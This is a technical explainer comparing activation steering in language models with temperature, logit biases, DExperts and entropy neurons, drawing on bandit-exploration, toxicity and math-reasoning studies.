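Attention computes keys and values at each position, and software caches them so that later positions can reuse them. For a given text, the cache is the same at every temperature. Adding a steering vector in a middle layer changes the keys and values in the layers after it, so it can affect later tokens even after steering stops and even if the text is the same as it would be without steering.

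If a token has already appeared, a repetition penalty usually divides its logit by a number above 1, or multiplies the logit by that number if it is negative. In the three-token example, a penalty of 1.8 lowers "terrible" from 2.5 to 1.39 after its first use, so "lovely" then has the highest logit, at 1.5. Unlike softmax, this rule depends on the absolute level of the logits. If all three logits were 10 higher, the same penalty would lower "terrible" from 12.5 to 6.9.

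### Why no temperature can replace steering

Suppose that token a has a higher logit than token b. For any positive temperature T,

z_a > z_b implies z_a/T > z_b/T, and therefore exp(z_a/T) > exp(z_b/T)

If token a has a higher logit than token b, dividing both logits by a positive temperature keeps a's logit higher. Softmax then exponentiates both and divides them by the same total, so a stays more probable than b. Temperature therefore never changes the order of the tokens. If steering puts b ahead of a, no temperature applied to the unsteered logits can do the same.

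This also limits how probable a token can become. The leading token is at least as probable as any other, so no other token can rise above ½ at any temperature. In the three-token example, "lovely" has a probability of 0.23 at T = 1 and approaches ⅓ as T rises. Steering at α = 1 raises its probability to 0.63. Top-k and top-p don't remove this limit on their own, because they drop tokens from the bottom of the ranking and multiply the remaining probabilities by the same number.

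Even when steering leaves the same token in the lead, temperature usually can't reproduce its effect, because temperature changes all margins by the same factor. "Terrible" leads "lovely" by 1 and "okay" by 1.5, so its second lead is 1.5 times its first at every temperature. Steering at α = 0.25 changes the leads to 0.5 and 1.25, a ratio of 2.5. The two controls match only if some constant c, the same for every token, satisfies

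α·s_t = (1/T − 1)·z_t(0) + c

where s_t is again the logit shift of token t per unit of α. Without the final normalisation, adding half of the final vector to itself would meet this condition. It would multiply every logit by 1.5, as a temperature of ⅔ does. A vector that favours some tokens over others for reasons unrelated to their current logits doesn't meet it.

### When steering is a token bias

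A logit bias adds a number b_t, chosen by the user, to the logit of token t at every step. Steering just before the unembedding, without normalisation, does the same with

b = α·W·v

so a list of biases can replace any such vector. The reverse isn't true. W·v is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so the possible patterns of bias have at most d dimensions, while a user can set every token's bias separately. For a desired list of biases b, the vector that comes closest in the least-squares sense is (WᵀW)⁻¹·Wᵀ·b, provided that the columns of W are independent.

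Tokens with similar rows are the hardest to separate, since

|b_a − b_b| ≤ |α|·‖v‖·‖w_a − w_b‖

If the two rows are almost the same, only a very long vector can favour one token over the other, and it is likely to shift the logits of many unrelated tokens too. Some patterns are impossible with a vector of any length. For example, if the row for "okay" lay halfway between those for "terrible" and "lovely", no vector could make "okay" the single most likely token, but a logit bias of 0.6 would raise its logit from 2.0 to 2.6, just above that of "terrible".

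A fixed bias is limited in a different way, because it can't adapt to the text. Han and colleagues point out that no fixed bias can make a model that always writes "AB" write "AB" and "BA" equally often. In a slightly softened version of their example, suppose the model prefers A as the first letter, B after "A", and A after "B", each time by a margin of 5. A bias of 5 in favour of B makes the two letters equally likely in first position. But it also cancels the preference for A after "B", so "BB" becomes as common as "BA". A vector added in a middle layer could in principle favour B at the first position and not at the second, because the later layers respond to the text so far.

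### Combining the logits of several models

Another way to make a bias depend on context is to compute it with other models. DExperts, a method from 2021, uses one model trained on text with the desired property and another trained on text with the opposite property. At each step it adds the difference between their logits to those of the main model:

z′ = z + α·(z⁺ − z⁻)

The two extra models receive the same text as the main model, so the bias changes from step to step. The bias can take patterns that the main model's unembedding matrix can't produce, but each token requires forward passes through two more models. Adding the bias doesn't change the main model's internal states.

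Han and colleagues' tests included a learned fixed bias, DExperts and LM-Steer, their method of changing the unembedding rows. For 762-million-parameter models, the results were as follows:

| Method | Toxicity score | Negative prompts continued positively | Positive prompts continued negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias per token | 0.270 | 26% | 26% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 36% | 64% |
| LM-Steer | 0.249 | 41% | 45% |

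The fixed bias reduced toxicity more than DExperts did, but it performed worst in both sentiment tests. DExperts and LM-Steer both adapt to context, yet their results also differed widely, so other factors must affect performance too.

### A direct comparison in a simple game

*Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) compares temperature and steering on a two-armed bandit, a standard test of how a decision-maker balances trying new options against repeating the best one so far. The prompt describes two buttons that give random numbers of points, and the model has to collect as many points as it can. At each step, the model writes a short thought and then names a button.

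Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, usually settled on one button after a few steps. Each button's points varied around an average with a standard deviation of 10. Committing early makes some sense when the averages are 95 and 105, but the model often chose the wrong button when they were 99 and 101. It also committed when both averages were 100.

The researchers ran 65 games of 50 steps for each setting. At each step they sampled 25 responses, used one to determine the move, and calculated the entropy of the button choice across all 25. This entropy is zero if all responses name the same button and log 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly. They then raised the sampling temperature in the game with equal averages until the responses no longer reliably named a button, but the model's tendency to commit early hardly changed.

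Steering did change it. Rahn and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and computed

v = (1/Z) Σ H_{k,t}·(h_{k,t} − h̄_k)

where H_{k,t} is the entropy of the button choice at step t of game k, h_{k,t} is the activation, h̄_k is the average activation in that game, and Z is the sum of all the entropies. This is a graded form of a contrastive vector. The deviations from h̄_k add up to zero within each game, so subtracting the game's average entropy from every H_{k,t} leaves v unchanged. Steps with above-average entropy then count positively and the others negatively.

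They added the vector at layer 16 with α = 2 as the model generated its response. The steered model kept switching between the buttons for longer, and its thoughts more often contained words such as "variance" and "uncertainty". In a separate test on 100 prompts, increasing α raised the entropy of the choice substantially before the responses became invalid, whereas changing the temperature had a negligible effect across its usable range. A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Steering also worked in DBRX, another open model, and vectors made from the button game worked in a version with slot machines.

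The vector may represent more than uncertainty. Entropy fell quickly during each game, so the formula also contrasts early steps with late ones. Part of the vector could represent how little has happened so far, which would also encourage exploration.

An invented example suggests why temperature failed. Suppose that after the thought, "2" leads "1" by 10 logits and leads each of 32,000 irrelevant tokens by 15. At T = 1, "2" has a probability of about 99%. At T = 2, the odds of "2" against "1" are still about 150 to 1, but the irrelevant tokens together have a probability of about 95%. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text incoherent long before "1" becomes a likely alternative to "2". Steering can reduce the lead of "2" over "1" without giving every other token a similar boost, and it can do so while the model is still writing the thought.

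Rahn and colleagues also found that late in a game, the thought often had no influence on the choice. After each token of an example response, they let the model finish the response 20 times and counted how often it chose each button. At step 4, the wording of the thought gradually determined the choice. By step 17, the model chose the same button regardless of how randomness changed the wording.

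### Later tests of temperature

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 in similar games, with temperatures from 0 to 2 and top-p at 0.5 or 1. They ran 200 games of 100 rounds at each setting. The models answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, so temperature acted directly on the choice.

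Even when both options gave a reward 25% of the time, the models at temperature zero made at least 80% of their choices on one option in between 90% and 97% of games. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Most of this behaviour persisted at higher temperatures. The clearest exception was Gemini at T = 2 in a game where one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. It switched after about half of its losses, chose the better option 65% of the time instead of 98%, and earned an average of 50 rewards instead of 74. The researchers attribute the drop in rewards to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, so more frequent choices of the worse option must explain more of it.

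*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) also reports no systematic change in strategy between low, default and high temperatures. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), however, reports a large effect in an agent that used a language model only to produce random guesses about each option's reward. The agent then acted on those guesses. Raising the model's temperature brought the agent's exploration closer to Thompson sampling, a classic strategy built on such guesses. The experiment had only 20 trials, but the result makes sense because the agent's exploration came from the sampled tokens.

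These studies test temperature and don't repeat the steering experiment. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports a related steering result from models that were listing animals. Compared with adding noise, adding a single direction changed how readily the models moved from one group of related animals to another. Steering against the direction worked less well in a Llama model.

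### Neurons that act like a temperature setting

A network can also contain neurons that act much like a temperature control. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP that add long vectors to the residual stream but have little direct effect on the logits. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they mainly change how widely the probabilities are spread.

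They work through the final normalisation. In the smallest GPT-2, the unembedding matrix multiplies about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions by almost zero. A vector n in those directions makes the stream longer without changing its dot product with any token's row. The normalisation then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits:

z(n) ≈ [r(0)/r(n)]·z(0)

Here r(0) and r(n) are the divisors before and after the addition. This is the earlier formula for steering at the last layer without the shift term, which leaves only the temperature-like factor. For example, suppose the final vector in the three-token example has a third coordinate, and every token's row has a zero in that position. Adding 3.57 to this coordinate doubles the vector's length from 2.06 to 4.12, which halves the logits from 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0 to 1.25, 0.75 and 0.5, just as T = 2 would.

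To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, both with the normalisation free to adjust and with its divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

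A user normally sets one temperature for the whole text, but an entropy neuron's effect changes from token to token. When GPT-2 read a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row, it became much more confident the second time, though one entropy neuron partly counteracted this. Limiting that neuron's activation to its average from the first reading lowered the entropy by up to 70%. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the loss when the model is confident and wrong.

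Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Such a neuron works like a fixed list of token biases scaled by an amount that depends on the context, so it can change how the tokens rank.

Steering and temperature are therefore harder to separate inside the network than in the sampler. A steering vector added after the last layer would have exactly the same effect as a temperature change if it lay entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. A vector added earlier could also change the model's confidence by activating entropy neurons.

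### Steering only where the model is uncertain

Several methods from 2026 use the entropy of the next-token probabilities to decide when to steer. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(t)·log p(t)

and it is zero when one token has all the probability. One reason to steer at high entropy is that low entropy guarantees a wide margin. The leading token's probability is at least exp(−H), so at H = 0.1 it is at least 0.90, and the token leads every rival by at least 2.2 logits. A small vector won't change the choice there. High entropy doesn't guarantee a narrow margin, though. If one token has half the probability and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 4.1, yet the leader is still 6.9 logits ahead.

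In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to math problems under greedy decoding. Their method, HEST, steers only when H is above a threshold, which was 1 for their main test model. It then reruns the forward pass for the latest token with an altered activation at one layer and picks the next token from the new logits. The altered keys and values stay in the cache. HEST moves each activation towards lower entropy, using a direction from a small network trained to order activations by entropy in a curved (hyperbolic) space.

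HEST steered 0.8% to 3% of the tokens in a typical solution. Across three models and two sets of problems, it improved accuracy in five of six cases, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Adding an ordinary difference-of-means vector at every token, computed from low- and high-entropy activations, lowered accuracy in all six cases, by 0.4 to 12.6 points.

Variants of the method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with 500 problems, help explain the difference:

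| Steering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.2% |
| HEST at high-entropy tokens | 76.0% |
| Fixed direction, same tokens and typical size | 76.0% |
| HEST direction and step size at every token | 74.0% |
| Difference-of-means vector at every token | 70.0% |

On these problems, a fixed direction did as well as the hyperbolic one when the researchers applied it sparingly. The vector in the last row was about five times as long as a HEST step, so length contributed to the damage as well as position. On the second set of problems, HEST gained 0.5 points and the fixed direction gained 0.1.

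The gains are small. Over all six cases, HEST corrected 88 wrong answers and made 63 correct ones wrong. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The researchers also chose the step size using the same problems on which they report results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a harder set, where the model was uncertain much more often, the same step size lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

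Other methods vary the intervention instead of switching it on and off. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) sets the strength at each reasoning step by how high the entropy ranks among previously recorded values. *The Density of Thought* (2026) corrects the cached keys and values directly, and the correction is positive for tokens whose entropy is more than 1.5 times the average.

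Entropy is less useful for choosing which tokens to steer when the goal is a tone or emotion. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared several selection rules, each steering the same share of tokens. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B towards less toxic text and towards expressions of fear or sadness. Their own two rules concentrate on tokens whose activations point least in the desired direction. When only a few tokens could be steered, these rules changed the text two to three times as much as steering high-entropy tokens, which did little better than choosing tokens at random. The entropy rules were simplified from a larger system, so the comparison doesn't test that full system.

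A plausible reason for the difference is that a solution to a math problem often branches where the model is uncertain, while a toxic sentence can be entirely predictable. When the toxic sentence is predictable, the next-token distribution has low entropy where steering is most needed, and the vector must be strong enough to overcome the top token's wide margin over the alternatives.

### Using steering and temperature together

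Because temperature can't change which token is most likely, it makes sense to choose the steering strength α first, by looking at the logits or the greedy output, and then set T for the desired amount of variety.

Top-p acts on the steered probabilities and can remove the effect of weak steering. In the more negative context, where the unsteered logits are 5, −1 and 1, steering at α = 1 raises the probability of "lovely" from 0.002 to 0.017. With p = 0.8, top-p still keeps only "terrible", so the output doesn't change. At α = 2.5, top-p keeps both "terrible" and "lovely", and "lovely" has a probability of 0.27 after rescaling.

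Lowering the temperature can undo one side effect of steering. When a vector added after the last layer lengthens the residual stream, the final normalisation flattens the distribution. Under RMSNorm, setting T = r(0)/r(α) reverses this exactly. In the normalised three-token example at α = 2, a temperature of 0.82 restores the logits from 0.41, 2.89 and 0.82 to roughly 0.5, 3.5 and 1.0, their values without normalisation. But this also raises the probability of "lovely" from 0.83 to 0.88, which would make the problem worse if steering had already made "lovely" too likely.

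Excessive steering makes the wrong token the most probable, and lowering the temperature makes the model choose that token more often. At very high steering strengths, where the same token is the most probable at every step, a lower temperature turns varied nonsense into repetition. Lowering the temperature also doesn't remove the altered keys and values from the cache or any bad tokens already in the text. Even under greedy decoding, which is the lowest temperature available, Zhang and colleagues' difference-of-means vector lowered one model's accuracy by 12.6 points.

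Changing the steering itself works better. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma at every token to reduce toxicity, the perplexity of its answers to ordinary instructions rose from 23.0 to 41.2, even with a repetition penalty. When they steered only about half the tokens at the same strength, perplexity was 28.1 if they chose high-entropy tokens and 23.9 if they used the better of their own two rules for choosing tokens.
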